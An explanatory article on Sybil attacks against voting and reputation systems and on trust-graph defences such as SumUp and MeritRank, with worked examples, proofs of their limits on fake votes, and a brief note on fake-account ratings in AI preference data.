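# Limiting the influence of fake accounts on user feedback without checking identities: SumUp, MeritRank and their use for AI training data

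## What is a Sybil attack on a feedback system, and what does it mean to tolerate one?

In a Sybil attack, one person or group uses many accounts to gain more influence over a system than one participant should have. Each of these accounts is called a Sybil identity, or Sybil. Websites rank news stories and videos by votes, online markets rank sellers by ratings, and AI companies collect thumbs up and thumbs down on their models' answers. These systems are vulnerable because they assume each account belongs to a different person. Some designs tolerate Sybil attacks, which means they let fake accounts in but limit the combined influence of each attacker's accounts. Examples are SumUp (2009), which counts votes, and MeritRank (2022), which scores contributors.

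The term "Sybil attack" dates from 2002, when Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* described the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (Yu, 2011) traces the word to a book about a patient with sixteen personalities. Douceur distinguished an entity, which acts, from an identity, which is the name the entity uses. If a network stores three copies of a file with three identities, but a single entity runs all three, the network effectively has one copy. A website with one owner and one central database has the same problem. Yu gives the example of Amazon, where malicious users can open extra accounts to change product ratings.

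### One person against 400

Suppose that 400 customers honestly rate a restaurant, giving it an average of two stars. The owner then opens 1,000 accounts and gives five stars from each. The owner's ratings now make up 71% of the 1,400 on the site, and the average has risen from 2.0 to 4.1. If this had been a yes-or-no vote, the owner would have won by 1,000 to 400 even with every customer voting against. No account broke a rule, since each rated the restaurant only once.

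A thousand fake accounts can be inexpensive to create. Most platforms require a code from a text message to open an account, and there is a thriving market in these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks their daily price in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge, where the index's team works, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. At those prices, codes for a thousand accounts would cost a restaurant owner $260 or $100. In Japan, at $4.93 each, they would cost nearly $5,000, which might deter a restaurant but probably not a well-funded political campaign.

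Sybil attacks happen in practice. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009), the paper that introduced SumUp, mentions an online poll on the best computer science school in which students wrote scripts to vote for their own school repeatedly. It also mentions commercial services that use votes from large numbers of Sybils to push a client's content to the top of sites such as YouTube.

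### Prevention, detection and tolerance

Prevention means stopping the owner from getting the 1,000 accounts. The site can ask for proof of identity, charge a fee, tie each account to a physical device, or set every newcomer a task that uses up computing power. In *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Levine, Shields and Margolin reviewed 90 papers that mention the problem and found that about half either proposed certification by a trusted authority or offered no solution. Certification works if somebody makes sure that each person gets only one identity, and Levine and colleagues note that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check. Douceur proved that without such an authority, prevention fails under any realistic conditions.

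Detection lets accounts in and then tries to find and remove the fake ones. If a detector catches 90% of the owner's accounts, 100 Sybils remain alongside 400 customers, and the average falls from 4.1 to 2.6 stars. But the owner can open 10,000 accounts instead. If the detector still catches 90%, 1,000 get through and the average returns to 4.1. Not every detector misses a fixed share of the fake accounts. Some look at who is connected to whom, and a large group of accounts with only a few links to the rest of the network stands out more as it grows.

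*Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, 2012) describes a different weakness of such detectors, which work well only if honest users form one tightly knit community. In many real networks, a good share of people belong to small clusters at the edges with few links to everybody else, and these clusters can look just like clusters of Sybils. An honest user whom the detector labels as fake loses all access, while a Sybil that it misses faces no restriction.

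A system is Sybil tolerant if an attacker's total influence stays within a fixed limit however many Sybils the attacker creates. The system does not have to determine which accounts are fake. If the limit in the restaurant case is five ratings, the owner's 1,000 accounts add only five ratings to the customers' 400, and the average moves from 2.00 to 2.04. With 10,000 accounts it is still 2.04. The owner still gains from the attack, because an ordinary customer gets only one rating. Researchers call a system Sybilproof only if creating Sybils brings no gain at all.

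A tolerance scheme can discard honest votes along with fake ones, and most of the honest votes lost come from people with few connections. Viswanath and colleagues think this harms those people less than detection would, since a tolerance scheme would usually block only some of their actions. They also point out that each application needs its own tolerance scheme, whereas any application can use the same list of suspect accounts from a detector.

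### Why the limit has to apply to the attacker

A rule of one vote per account doesn't limit an attacker's total influence when accounts are free, because that total is the limit per account multiplied by the number of accounts, and the attacker chooses how many to open. Making the limit stricter doesn't help. If the site counts new accounts at half weight, the attacker opens twice as many.

A limit per attacker caps an attacker's total influence, however many accounts they create. But the site doesn't know which accounts belong to the same person, so it has to tie influence to something an attacker can't gain just by creating more accounts. SumUp and MeritRank both use links from other people.

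Both start from a trust graph, a network in which accounts are nodes and a link records that one user trusts or has endorsed another. An attacker can freely create any number of Sybils and link them to each other. But an attack edge, a link from an honest user to an account that the attacker controls, requires the honest user's agreement. Yu points out that the number of attack edges doesn't depend on the number of Sybils, and that the defence has no information about which links are attack edges. It doesn't need that information as long as everything the attacker's accounts do has to pass through the attack edges.

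In an example from Viswanath and colleagues, each link in a network carries a number of credits, and every action by a user spends some. A group of misbehaving accounts has two links to the rest of the network, one with 3 credits and one with 2. The group can spend a total of 5 credits among the well-behaved users, however many accounts it contains, because credits on links inside the group can't be spent outside it.

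The limit on an attacker's influence therefore depends on the number of attack edges. An attacker who persuades twice as many honest people to link to Sybils gets roughly twice the influence. The approach depends on such links being hard to get, which is an empirical claim about how people behave.

The graph also needs a starting point, a node that the system already trusts and from which it measures trust. This node is called the seed, or the vote collector in SumUp. Without it, the system could not tell the honest network from a link-for-link copy that an attacker built out of Sybils, because the two would have the same structure. A site can choose one seed for everybody or let each user be their own seed, in which case two users may see different totals for the same item.

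### Maximum flow and random walks on six accounts

This example network has six accounts. S is the seed, A and B are honest users, and X, Y and Z all belong to one attacker. S trusts A and B, who also trust each other. B mistakenly trusts X as well, and this link is the only attack edge. The attacker has linked X to Y and Z.

One way to measure trust is maximum flow, the most units that can travel between two points of a network without exceeding any link's capacity. For votes, a link's capacity is the number of votes it may carry to the vote collector. In this example, every link can carry one vote, and all five accounts other than S vote on the same article. Votes travel back along the links of trust, so Y's vote goes to X, then to B, then to S. This fills the attack edge, so neither X nor Z can get a vote through. The attacker gets at most one vote, even with 1,000 Sybils behind X.

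S has only two links, so only two of the five votes can arrive, and if one of them is the attacker's, A's or B's vote isn't counted. Tran and colleagues describe this congestion around the collector as the main obstacle to counting votes with plain maximum flow. If the capacity of each of S's links is raised to two, three votes arrive: A's, B's and one of the attacker's. But if every link in the network is raised to two, the attacker gets a second vote. Much of SumUp's design concerns where to add capacity.

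A random walk is another way to measure trust on the same network. It starts at the seed and follows links chosen at random in proportion to their weight. With equal weights, a walk from S is equally likely to go to A or B. From A it can only go to B, and from B it is equally likely to go to A or X. So a quarter of all walks cross the attack edge within two steps, and half within three. If B had given A three times as much positive feedback as it gave X, a walk at B would go to A three times out of four, and fewer walks would reach the attacker. A system scores each account by running many walks and recording how often they reach it.

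The chance that a walk crosses from B to X doesn't depend on how many Sybils are behind X. The number does affect what happens after the crossing, because the attacker created all the links there and can send the walk through one Sybil after another, giving each some score. If the attacker's accounts never link back to honest users and nothing stops the walk, every walk eventually ends up among them. Systems of this type therefore cut walks off. MeritRank ends them at random, and its transitivity decay is the chance that a walk ends at each step.

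### Counting votes is not the same as scoring people

SumUp selects which votes to count on one object, such as a news story, while MeritRank gives a reputation score to each person who contributes to a project. Reputation here means the trust attached to an author, which summarizes their track record, as in Prost (2026), *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) is aimed at online organisations that keep a common treasury on a blockchain and want to pay members according to their contributions.

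Weighting each vote by the voter's score may not solve the voting problem, even if the score is a good one. Suppose every link in the six-account example again has a capacity of one, and each account is scored separately by the maximum flow between it and S. A and B get 2 each, because two separate paths connect each of them to the seed. X, Y and Z get 1 each. No Sybil can score above 1, but the attack edge is counted again for every account the system scores. The attacker therefore holds 3 points in total against 4 for A and B, and two more Sybils are enough to outvote them. When SumUp counts votes, all the attacker's votes have to share that one link at the same time.

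Nasrulin and colleagues call this trick a parallel attack. In 2009, Tran and colleagues had pointed out the same problem in Appleseed, an older reputation system. An attacker could not raise the score of a main account by adding Sybils, but the Sybils got scores almost as good, and together they could cast many votes.

The two systems therefore set different limits. In SumUp, the number of the attacker's votes that count on one object should, with high probability, not exceed the number of attack edges. In MeritRank, the combined score of the attacker's Sybils may not exceed a fixed multiple of the score the attacker earned through honest work, however many Sybils there are. Attack edges also mean slightly different things, because SumUp's trust links typically reflect social relationships outside the site, while MeritRank's links record feedback on contributions. MeritRank's model assumes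 that even an attacker has to do some real work before an honest member gives them any feedback.

### Ratings of AI outputs

Preference data are human judgements of AI outputs, such as a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers to the same question. Developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs like those people rated well. They commonly train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If anybody can open an account and rate answers, and the developer doesn't filter the ratings, 1,000 judgements from one person count as much in training as 1,000 judgements from different people.

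## Why can a feedback system not simply keep fake accounts out?

A site that wants one account per person has to find out whether two accounts belong to different people. Douceur listed three sources for that information: a trusted agency, the site's own tests of the accounts, and vouching by accounts it has already accepted. A website's owner could act as the agency, but owning the database doesn't tell the owner who is behind each account. Without an agency, the site has only tests and vouching, and Douceur proved four results about their limits. He assumed conditions that favor the defender, in which every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption or flood the network.

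### Testing accounts without an authority

A site can show that two accounts have different owners only by setting a task that one owner couldn't do alone. For example, it might send every account a puzzle that takes a minute of computing, assuming that nobody can solve two in the time allowed. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest user's device, perhaps an old phone. An attacker whose server is 1,000 times as fast can solve 1,000 puzzles in the same minute. In general, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest user can pass as ρ users.

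The test also works only if every account takes it at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can solve one puzzle, open an account and move on to the next. Most websites register people all year round, so a computer that solves one puzzle a minute could open 525,600 accounts in a year.

Storage is a partial exception. The site can give each account a large block of random data and keep asking for pieces of it. An attacker who reuses the disk space for a new account will eventually fail a check on the old one. But honest users have to use most of their storage for the test.

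If a site admits anybody whom three members vouch for, an attacker who gets three accounts in can use them to vouch for a fourth, and so on without limit. Members also have to coordinate when they test newcomers. If 300 honest members each run their tests whenever it suits them, even an attacker with the weakest computer in the network can show one identity to the first three members, another to the next three, and so on, and end up with 100 accepted identities.

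A system can therefore keep fake accounts out without an authority only if all participants have nearly the same resources, everybody tests all the accounts at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur's claim that no large system can meet these conditions is a judgement about real networks that he does not prove, but a public website plainly does not meet the first two.

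Some systems rely implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is CFS, a shared file storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on ICANN, the organization that oversees how those addresses are assigned. He warned that a proposed change to internet addresses, meant to improve privacy, would remove much of the protection this gave against fake identities. Similarly, a website that asks for a phone number depends on phone companies.

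### What one more account costs

Requiring a payment, computation or a phone number for each account deters attackers who expect to gain less than the accounts cost them. It doesn't limit other attackers, who can double their number of accounts by spending twice as much. Accounts can also cost much less than the site expects.

*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one resource can support several accounts. If a phone number can verify five accounts, the attacker buys it once and uses it five times. The paper's main example uses prices from 2013 and 2014 for phone-verified Google accounts. A verification code cost 14 cents and a SIM card between 14 and 42 cents. Getting past the CAPTCHA and getting an email address added about half a cent per account.

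At those prices, an honest user who needed one account would have paid 14.6 cents. An attacker who registered five accounts with each SIM card would have paid between 3.4 and 9.0 cents per account. A designer who assumed one phone number per account would have overestimated the cost of an attack by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. If a card could still be used for another account, the attacker would have paid only the half cent to add it.

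The capacity of five accounts per phone number is an estimate, based on the finding that numbers with at least five accounts held 58% of abusive accounts. The cheapest accounts on the market sold for 8.5 cents, less than the cost of verifying each with its own number. Sharing numbers between accounts would explain that price, though Maleki and colleagues say the prices don't prove it.

At the recent US price of $0.26 per code, the restaurant owner's 1,000 accounts would cost about $266, including CAPTCHAs and email addresses. With five accounts on each 42-cent SIM card, they would cost about $90. These totals are only an illustration, because they combine a recent code price with SIM prices more than ten years old. Nobody has published a complete set of current prices.

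Raising prices can hurt honest users instead of attackers. In the example with 42-cent SIM cards, adding a cent to the price of every code costs the honest user a cent and the attacker nothing, because the attacker buys SIM cards instead. A limit of three accounts per number removes the attacker's saving without changing the price of a single account, but it also restricts people with a good reason to keep more accounts on one number. The limit only restores the price that the designer intended, so 1,000 accounts would still cost about $146.

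Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays, relaxed such a limit in 2023. It raised the number of relays allowed per internet address from two to eight. An attacker who wanted a quarter of the relays that help users find hidden websites then needed 118 addresses instead of 469. Maleki and colleagues calculate that the cost of such an attack fell by 8% to 72%, depending on how expensive an address is compared with running a relay. They don't claim that anyone took advantage of the change.

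Computing puzzles avoid this kind of sharing, since the work done to solve one can't be reused. But Maleki and colleagues cite an analysis by Laurie and Clayton, who concluded that puzzles wouldn't stop spam. Spammers can use large numbers of hijacked computers, and a puzzle hard enough to deter them would also burden legitimate senders. Newer designs by Gupta and colleagues work better because honest users do much less computing than the attacker during a heavy attack. An attacker willing to do enough computing can still gain influence, though.

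### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

An attacker can also use accounts one after another, abandoning each when its reputation goes bad. This is called whitewashing. Loiseau (2016) analyses it with a simple game in the lecture slides *Network Economics*. Players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0.

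Suppose everybody can see each player's record and refuses to cooperate with known cheats. Cheating then gains a player one point now and loses one point in every later round. Players will cooperate as long as they value the next round at least half as much as the present one. But if players can change names freely and others trust newcomers, a player who cheats and returns under a new name each time gets two points every round.

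An entry fee can stop this, and distrust of newcomers can have the same effect. Suppose established members cheat every newcomer once. A newcomer who cooperates then gets −1 in the first round instead of 1, so a player who changes names loses two points to gain one. Honest newcomers lose the same two points. The group also loses, because the two players in such a meeting get 1 point between them instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. According to Prost's summary, Friedman and Resnick found that a community has to distrust newcomers when names are easy to change, and that this is inefficient.

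On a rating site, distrust could mean that a new account's ratings count for little until it has built up a good record. That removes the reason to replace an account that has a bad record with a new one, but it doesn't stop the restaurant owner from running 1,000 accounts side by side until they all have good records. The attack takes longer and costs more, but there is still no limit on how many accounts the owner can use.

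Friedman and Resnick also found an exception, a free pseudonym that its owner can never replace. If each person can have only one pseudonym, a newcomer can't be a cheat returning under a new one, so nobody has to distrust newcomers. Standard cryptography can keep the owner's name secret, but somebody still has to make sure that each person gets only one pseudonym.

### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood means showing that an account belongs to a real person who doesn't already have one, ideally without revealing who they are. One proposal is the pseudonym party, where people gather in person at the same time and each receives one credential. This meets Douceur's first two conditions with bodies instead of computers, because each person has only one body and can't attend two parties at once.

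If such a scheme worked for everybody, the restaurant owner could submit only one rating, and the site could simply count ratings without a trust graph. Newcomers also wouldn't be disadvantaged by other people's cheating. This is a much stronger result than a limit on an attacker's influence, and a site that can achieve it with little effort or expense probably should.

But Levine and colleagues point out that checking people in person can be expensive and slow for a large system. The issuer also has to find and cancel lost or stolen credentials. People who can't travel to a party lose their vote, and document-based schemes exclude people without documents. Biometric schemes may save people the journey, but they require physical data that people can't change after a leak. Nasrulin and colleagues also object to such checks in open networks because they undermine participants' privacy.

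A credential shows that a person is behind an account, not that the ratings are that person's own opinion. The restaurant owner could pay 50 people to leave five-star ratings. That would probably cost more per rating than a text-message code, and it would be harder to hide, but personhood checks alone wouldn't stop it.

### The copied network, and how a seed defeats it

A site that makes none of these checks still has a record of which accounts trust one another, but Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of methods cannot use such a record to pick out the genuine accounts. A reputation function takes a trust graph and gives each account a score. It is symmetric if the score depends only on an account's place in the pattern of links, so that renaming the accounts changes nothing. Cheng and Friedman showed that no symmetric reputation function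 is Sybilproof. This includes PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by their links.

In the proof, an attacker copies the whole graph. Suppose Carol has the highest score in a network of 500 accounts and Dave has a low one. Dave opens 500 Sybils and links them exactly as the real accounts are linked, so one of them takes Carol's place in the copy. The graph now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function has to give the fake Carol the same score as the real one, so Dave owns an account that ties for first place. The only symmetric functions that are immune to this attack give everybody the same score, which makes them useless. Loiseau adds a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric functions fail even if an attacker can add only one account.

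A trusted seed breaks the symmetry between the original accounts and their copies. If the attacker in the six-account example copied S, A and B as well, no flow or walk would start at the copy of S, and trust could reach the copies only through B's mistaken link to X. Cheng and Friedman found that some asymmetric functions are Sybilproof.

Maximum flow from a seed is sybilproof for scores but not for rankings. Creating Sybils can't give any of the attacker's accounts a higher score than the original account had, but it can move the attacker up the ranking by lowering somebody else's score. Suppose the seed's link to an attacker has a weight of 2, the seed's link to Carol has a weight of 1, and the attacker's link to Carol has a weight of 2. Carol scores 3 and the attacker scores 2. The attacker then creates a Sybil that nobody trusts and replaces their own link to Carol with one from the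 Sybil. Carol's score falls to 1, which puts the attacker ahead with an unchanged score of 2.

PathRank, which ranks accounts by their shortest path of trust from the seed, is Sybilproof in both senses. Sybils can't shorten the attacker's path, since that path has to enter through an attack edge. The attacker also can't lengthen the paths of higher-ranked accounts, because those paths are shorter and don't pass through the attacker.

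Both guarantees concern the attacker's best account, not the total. A parallel attack therefore works against PathRank as well as against maximum flow.

Choosing a seed also requires a little of the authority that Douceur said was missing, because somebody has to decide from outside the graph that one account is genuine. This is far easier than vouching for every user, and a site can use a staff member's account as the seed.

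### Is there a trilemma?

Nasrulin and colleagues combined several of these difficulties into a conjecture called the decentralized reputation trilemma. It states that a reputation system can have at most two of three properties: being generalizable (it can score any kind of contribution), trustless (it doesn't rely on any particular party) and fully Sybil-resistant (an attacker can't unfairly manipulate the results by controlling several identities). They don't prove the conjecture, but they support it with three methods that each give up one property.

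| Method | Generalizable | Trustless | Sybil resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted oracle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cryptographic proofs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback aggregation | Yes | Yes | No |

A trusted oracle is a service that calculates everybody's score and has to be believed by everybody. It fits the conjecture, but its Sybil resistance comes from checking identities. An oracle that doesn't check identities has only the first property. This example is close to Douceur's argument, with the oracle as the central authority.

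Cryptographic proofs can also remove the advantage of splitting into several accounts. A computer can prove that it stores a certain amount of data, and ten accounts that share one disk can't prove more storage in total than one account could. Nobody has to trust someone else to keep score. But there's no comparable proof that a restaurant review is honest or that a colleague's advice was useful.

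Feedback aggregation, where participants rate one another and the system combines the ratings, is the hardest case for the conjecture. PathRank can use any kind of feedback, and it needs no trusted third party if each user is their own seed. If Sybil resistance means that the score of an attacker's best account can't rise, PathRank has all three properties and the conjecture is false. But PathRank is not Sybil-resistant, and so not a counterexample, if the definition requires that the attacker's total score can't rise. Nasrulin and colleagues' wording allows either definition, although their formal model of an attack adds up the scores of all the Sybils.

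A simpler system, in which each user scores other people only on direct dealings with them, seems to have all three properties on both readings. It works for any kind of contribution, relies on nobody else, and gives nothing to 1,000 accounts that the user has never dealt with. But it can't score strangers, which is what most people want a reputation system for. The conjecture therefore needs a fourth condition, that scores carry over to people the user hasn't met. With that condition, the choice becomes how far trust should carry, and MeritRank's decay rules are a way of adjusting this.

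For now, the trilemma is better read as a description of the trade-offs in known designs than as a law. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) proposed a minimal set of requirements under which a reputation mechanism could resist the Sybil attacks they studied.

It also matters less to a website with a single owner. The users already trust the owner to count the votes, so they lose little by giving up trustlessness. The owner could get Sybil resistance by checking identities, but this would cost money, reduce privacy and drive away some users. An owner who doesn't check identities can still choose the seed.

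## How does SumUp limit the number of fake votes?

Tran and colleagues designed SumUp for a site with a single owner, who has all the votes and the whole trust graph. SumUp has to decide which votes on an object to count when any share of them could come from Sybils. They call this the vote aggregation problem and set three goals. SumUp should count a large share of the honest votes. It should count no more of the attacker's votes than there are attack edges, however many Sybils the attacker creates. It should also eventually ignore accounts that keep casting dishonest votes. The basic design serves the first two goals, and penalties after negative feedback serve the third.

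A vote can be for or against, or it can be a rating on a scale. SumUp selects the votes and leaves the ranking to whatever method the site uses. Many of these methods use the number of votes as well as their average, so a small sample of honest votes would make a popular article look obscure, even though the sample might have the right average.

In the restaurant example, if five honest people have each linked to one of the owner's accounts, SumUp should count most of the 400 customers' votes and at most five from the owner's accounts.

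### Why one vote per link isn't enough

In the six-account example, plain maximum flow with a capacity of one on every link limited the attacker to one vote, but the collector could count only as many votes as it had links. In the YouTube network that Tran and colleagues used for their tests, half the users had at most two links and 90% had at most 12. A typical collector could therefore count only two votes out of 400. Raising every link's capacity to 200 would let that collector count all 400, but an attacker with two attack edges could then supply all the counted votes.

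SumUp adds capacity only near the collector, for two reasons. First, few users vote on any one object, so the collector needs room for votes from only a small part of the network. On Digg, a site where users voted on news articles, 99% of popular articles had fewer than 4,000 votes, or votes from about 1% of active users. Second, honest votes mostly get stuck close to the collector, where all the paths come together. The attacker's votes get stuck there too, but they also get stuck at the attack edges, which are probably far from the collector if the network is large and has few of them. Extra capacity near the collector therefore helps honest votes without increasing the capacity of the attack edges.

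Tying capacity to distance is older than SumUp. Advogato, a website for free software developers that opened in 1999, used it to decide which members to accept into the community. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) describes how the site calculated a flow of trust from a seed through its members, whose capacities depended on their distance from the seed. According to *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004), the seed had a capacity of 800, members one or two links away had 200, and members three links away had 50. Each member used one unit to be accepted and could pass on the rest, so an attacker who tricked a member with a capacity of 50 could get at most 49 fake accounts accepted through that member.

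Ruderman also found a way around this limit. In his example, an attacker tricks one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 members at the edge of the network with a capacity of 1 each. That should allow at most 399 fake accounts. But one of the attacker's accounts then links to the 400 outer members, which moves them closer to the seed and raises each of their capacities to 25, so the limit rises to 9,999. The attack works because Advogato gave every member at a given distance the same capacity, no matter how many members were at that distance.

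SumUp divides a fixed total among the links. An attacker who moves an account closer to the collector can redirect some of this total but can't increase it. Advogato also accepted only a limited set of members. Tran and colleagues object that if a site used Advogato to count votes, most users wouldn't be able to vote.

### Handing out the tickets

SumUp distributes the extra capacity as tickets. The total number of tickets is Cmax, which is also roughly the largest number of votes on the object that SumUp can count.

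1. SumUp sorts the accounts into levels by their distance from the collector. The collector is at level 0, the accounts it trusts directly are at level 1, the accounts they trust are at level 2, and so on.
2. The collector divides the Cmax tickets evenly among its links.
3. Each account that receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest evenly among its links to the next level. Links to the same level, or back towards the collector, get no tickets.
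4. The capacity of each link is the number of tickets it received plus one.

Tran and colleagues work through an example with six tickets. The collector trusts two accounts, A and B, and sends three tickets to each. A keeps one and passes on two, so one of its three links to level 2 gets nothing. B also keeps one and passes on two. Four tickets therefore reach level 2, where four accounts keep one each, leaving none for level 3. The collector can now count six votes, whereas with a capacity of one on every link it could have counted only two.

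Tran and colleagues exempt the collector's own links from the extra unit in their paper, so each has a capacity of three and exactly six votes can arrive. But in their conference slides, they give these links a capacity of four. The difference hardly matters when there are hundreds of tickets.

Tran and colleagues call the accounts that received tickets the vote envelope. There are Cmax of these accounts, and the links inside the envelope have enough capacity for each account to send one vote to the collector. Every link outside the envelope has a capacity of one, so a voter there needs a path into the envelope made up of links that no other vote has used.

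How much an attacker gains from an attack edge depends on where it is. These are the results for different positions in the six-ticket example, using the paper's version of the capacities:

| Position of the attack edge | Tickets on it | Attacker's votes it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 0 | 1 |
| From A to level 2, on the link that got no ticket | 0 | 1 |
| From A to level 2, on a link with a ticket | 1 | 2 |
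| From the collector to A | 3 | 3 |

In the last case, A itself belongs to the attacker, who can supply half of the six votes. With 1,000 tickets and the same two links, the attacker could supply 500 votes. An attack edge outside the envelope would still carry only one vote.

### Removing links and finding paths

Before handing out tickets, SumUp removes links until most accounts have no more than three incoming ones. An honest user needs only one path to cast their one vote, but an attacker's account with ten incoming links from honest users has ten attack edges, which pruning reduces to three.

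SumUp can't limit each account to a single incoming link, because the network would then be a tree with only one path from each voter to the collector, and votes would be lost whenever that path was full. Allowing three links gives honest voters some alternatives. SumUp first keeps only the links that lead from one level to the next, then removes incoming links from any account that still has more than three. Accounts left with fewer than three get back some of the links they lost. Finally, any account with no outgoing links gets one back. Pruning doesn't change any account's distance from the collector, so it doesn't interfere with the tickets.

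An attacker can avoid pruning by spreading ten attack edges over four accounts, since the limit applies to each account separately. Tran and colleagues speculate that this is harder than it sounds, because an account that already has many honest friends can more easily trick another person into trusting it, and spreading the edges makes each account less credible.

After setting the capacities, SumUp looks for a path for each vote. A standard maximum-flow method may have to examine every link in the network for each vote, and the YouTube network had about 3.5 million links. SumUp instead uses a greedy search, which starts at the voter and moves one level closer to the collector whenever a link with spare capacity allows it. When no such link is available, the search can take a detour by stepping sideways or backwards, up to 20 times by default. It visits at most Δ + 2t accounts, where Δ is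 the longest distance between any two accounts and t is the number of detours allowed. Tran and colleagues put Δ at about 20 for a social network of a few million people, so a search with the default limit visits at most about 60 accounts.

This shortcut sometimes misses a path and so loses an honest vote. It can't let extra Sybil votes through, because every path it finds still has to fit within the capacities.

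### How many of the attacker's votes get through

Tran and colleagues prove their limits for an expander graph, which is a network without bottlenecks. Any group containing up to half the accounts has many links to the rest, in proportion to its size. They also assume that each attack edge is a random link in the network. The expected number of votes that one attack edge can carry is then

1 + O((Cmax/n) log Cmax)

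where n is the number of accounts in the network and Cmax is the number of tickets. The O means that the second term is at most some constant multiple of the expression in brackets. The 1 is the capacity that every link has without any tickets, and the second term is the average number of tickets on an attack edge.

The proof considers one level at a time. Suppose a network has a million accounts and the collector has 1,000 tickets. If a level has 50 accounts, a random attack edge leads there with a probability of at most 50 in a million. At most 1,000 tickets reach that level over at least 50 links, an average of at most 20 per link. Multiplying the probability by this average gives an expected value of at most 0.001 tickets. If the level has 500 accounts, the attack edge is ten times as likely to lead there, but the average link has at most two tickets, so the result is the same. The size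 of the level cancels out, so each level contributes at most Cmax/n, the number of tickets divided by the number of accounts.

In an expander graph, the number of accounts grows exponentially with distance. Each account keeps a ticket, so the tickets run out after a number of levels proportional to log Cmax. If every level is at least twice as large as the one before, 1,000 tickets last for about ten levels. The second term is then about 0.01, and an attacker with 100 attack edges can expect about 101 votes to be counted.

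The second term becomes negligible in a large network as long as Cmax grows more slowly than n, for example in proportion to the square root of n. Yu similarly describes the guarantee as just over one Sybil per attack edge when a small fraction of honest users vote.

The number of fake votes varies around this average. Usually all the attack edges are outside the envelope and carry one vote each, but occasionally one is close to the collector and carries many more. Tran and colleagues also show that the probability of at least one of e attack edges falling inside the envelope is less than e × Cmax/n, because the envelope contains at most Cmax accounts. For 100 attack edges and 1,000 tickets in a network of a million accounts, the probability is less than 10%. An attacker with 1,000 attack edges would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one inside. With that many attack edges, the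 average limit still holds, but the stricter limit of one vote per attack edge probably doesn't.

### What SumUp owes to SybilLimit

The idea of limiting an attacker by the number of attack edges came from earlier work, including *SybilLimit*, a 2008 method by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues for deciding which accounts to accept. SybilLimit uses random walks to hold the number of accepted Sybils to O(log n) per attack edge, which was about ten in a simulated network with a million honest users. If a site counted only the votes of accounts that SybilLimit accepted, a restaurant owner with five attack edges would get about 50 votes instead of five.

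SybilLimit lets in more Sybils than SumUp because its list of accepted accounts must have room for all the honest users, whether they vote or not. SumUp makes a new selection for each object and needs room only for that object's voters. SumUp's advantage shrinks as more people vote. If nearly everyone votes on the same object, Cmax has to be close to n, and SumUp's limit also becomes O(log n) per attack edge. SumUp needs a map of the whole network, while in SybilLimit each user only has to know their own neighbors.

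Yu and colleagues also proved that any method that recognizes Sybils by how slowly random walks spread through the network will accept at least some constant number of Sybils per attack edge, and can't do much better than one. An attacker with one account and one honest friend looks the same as an ordinary newcomer, so a system that counts the newcomer's vote must also count the attacker's.

### How many honest votes get through

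The second theorem concerns the first goal. If Cmax honest users vote, the expected share of their votes that SumUp can collect is

((d − λ2)/d) × (1 − Cmax/n)

Here d is the number of links each account has, which the theorem assumes is the same for every account. The symbol λ2 stands for the second-largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every account and a 1 wherever two accounts are linked. It measures how close the network is to splitting into unconnected pieces. If the network is already split in two, λ2 equals d and the formula gives zero. The better connected the network, the smaller λ2 is and the larger the share of honest votes.

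The proof uses the fact that the maximum flow between two groups of accounts equals the capacity of the smallest-capacity cut that separates them. Here the groups are the envelope, which has room for Cmax votes, and the honest voters. If a cut divides the network into parts with a and b accounts, a theorem about expanders guarantees at least (d − λ2) × a × b/n links between them. This bound is smallest when one part contains only Cmax accounts, where it equals (d − λ2) × Cmax × (1 − Cmax/n). Tran and colleagues divide this by d to get the number of votes, because each vote uses only one of the voter's d links. Dividing again by the number of voters, Cmax, gives the share.

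The theorem's guarantee is weak when people have few links, even in the best-connected network possible. According to the Alon–Boppana bound, a result in graph theory, λ2 can't be much less than 2√(d − 1) in a large network. If everybody has ten links, λ2 is therefore at least about 6, and the theorem guarantees no more than about 40% of the honest votes. With 100 links each, it guarantees at most about 80%.

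SumUp does better than this. The theorem states the share as an exact value, but the proof only shows that it is at least that large. In their slides, Tran and colleagues say that nearly 100% of honest votes can get through on a random graph, and in their tests on real networks, usually over 90% did. The formula is more useful for showing that bottlenecks make SumUp lose honest votes. If a small cluster of voters is outside the envelope and has only one link to everyone else, the voters share a single path with a capacity of one, so only one of their votes can count, just as with Sybils behind an attack edge.

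### Choosing the number of tickets

Ideally, Cmax would equal the number of honest people voting on the object. Fewer tickets would make SumUp lose honest votes, while more would make the envelope larger and more likely to contain an attack edge. But the site's operators don't know how many votes are honest, and they can't use the total because the attacker can inflate it at will.

SumUp sets the number of tickets it hands out, Cmax, based on how many votes it manages to collect. It starts with a Cmax of 100. If it collects more than ρ × Cmax votes, where ρ is 0.5 by default, it doubles Cmax and collects the votes again. Otherwise, it stops.

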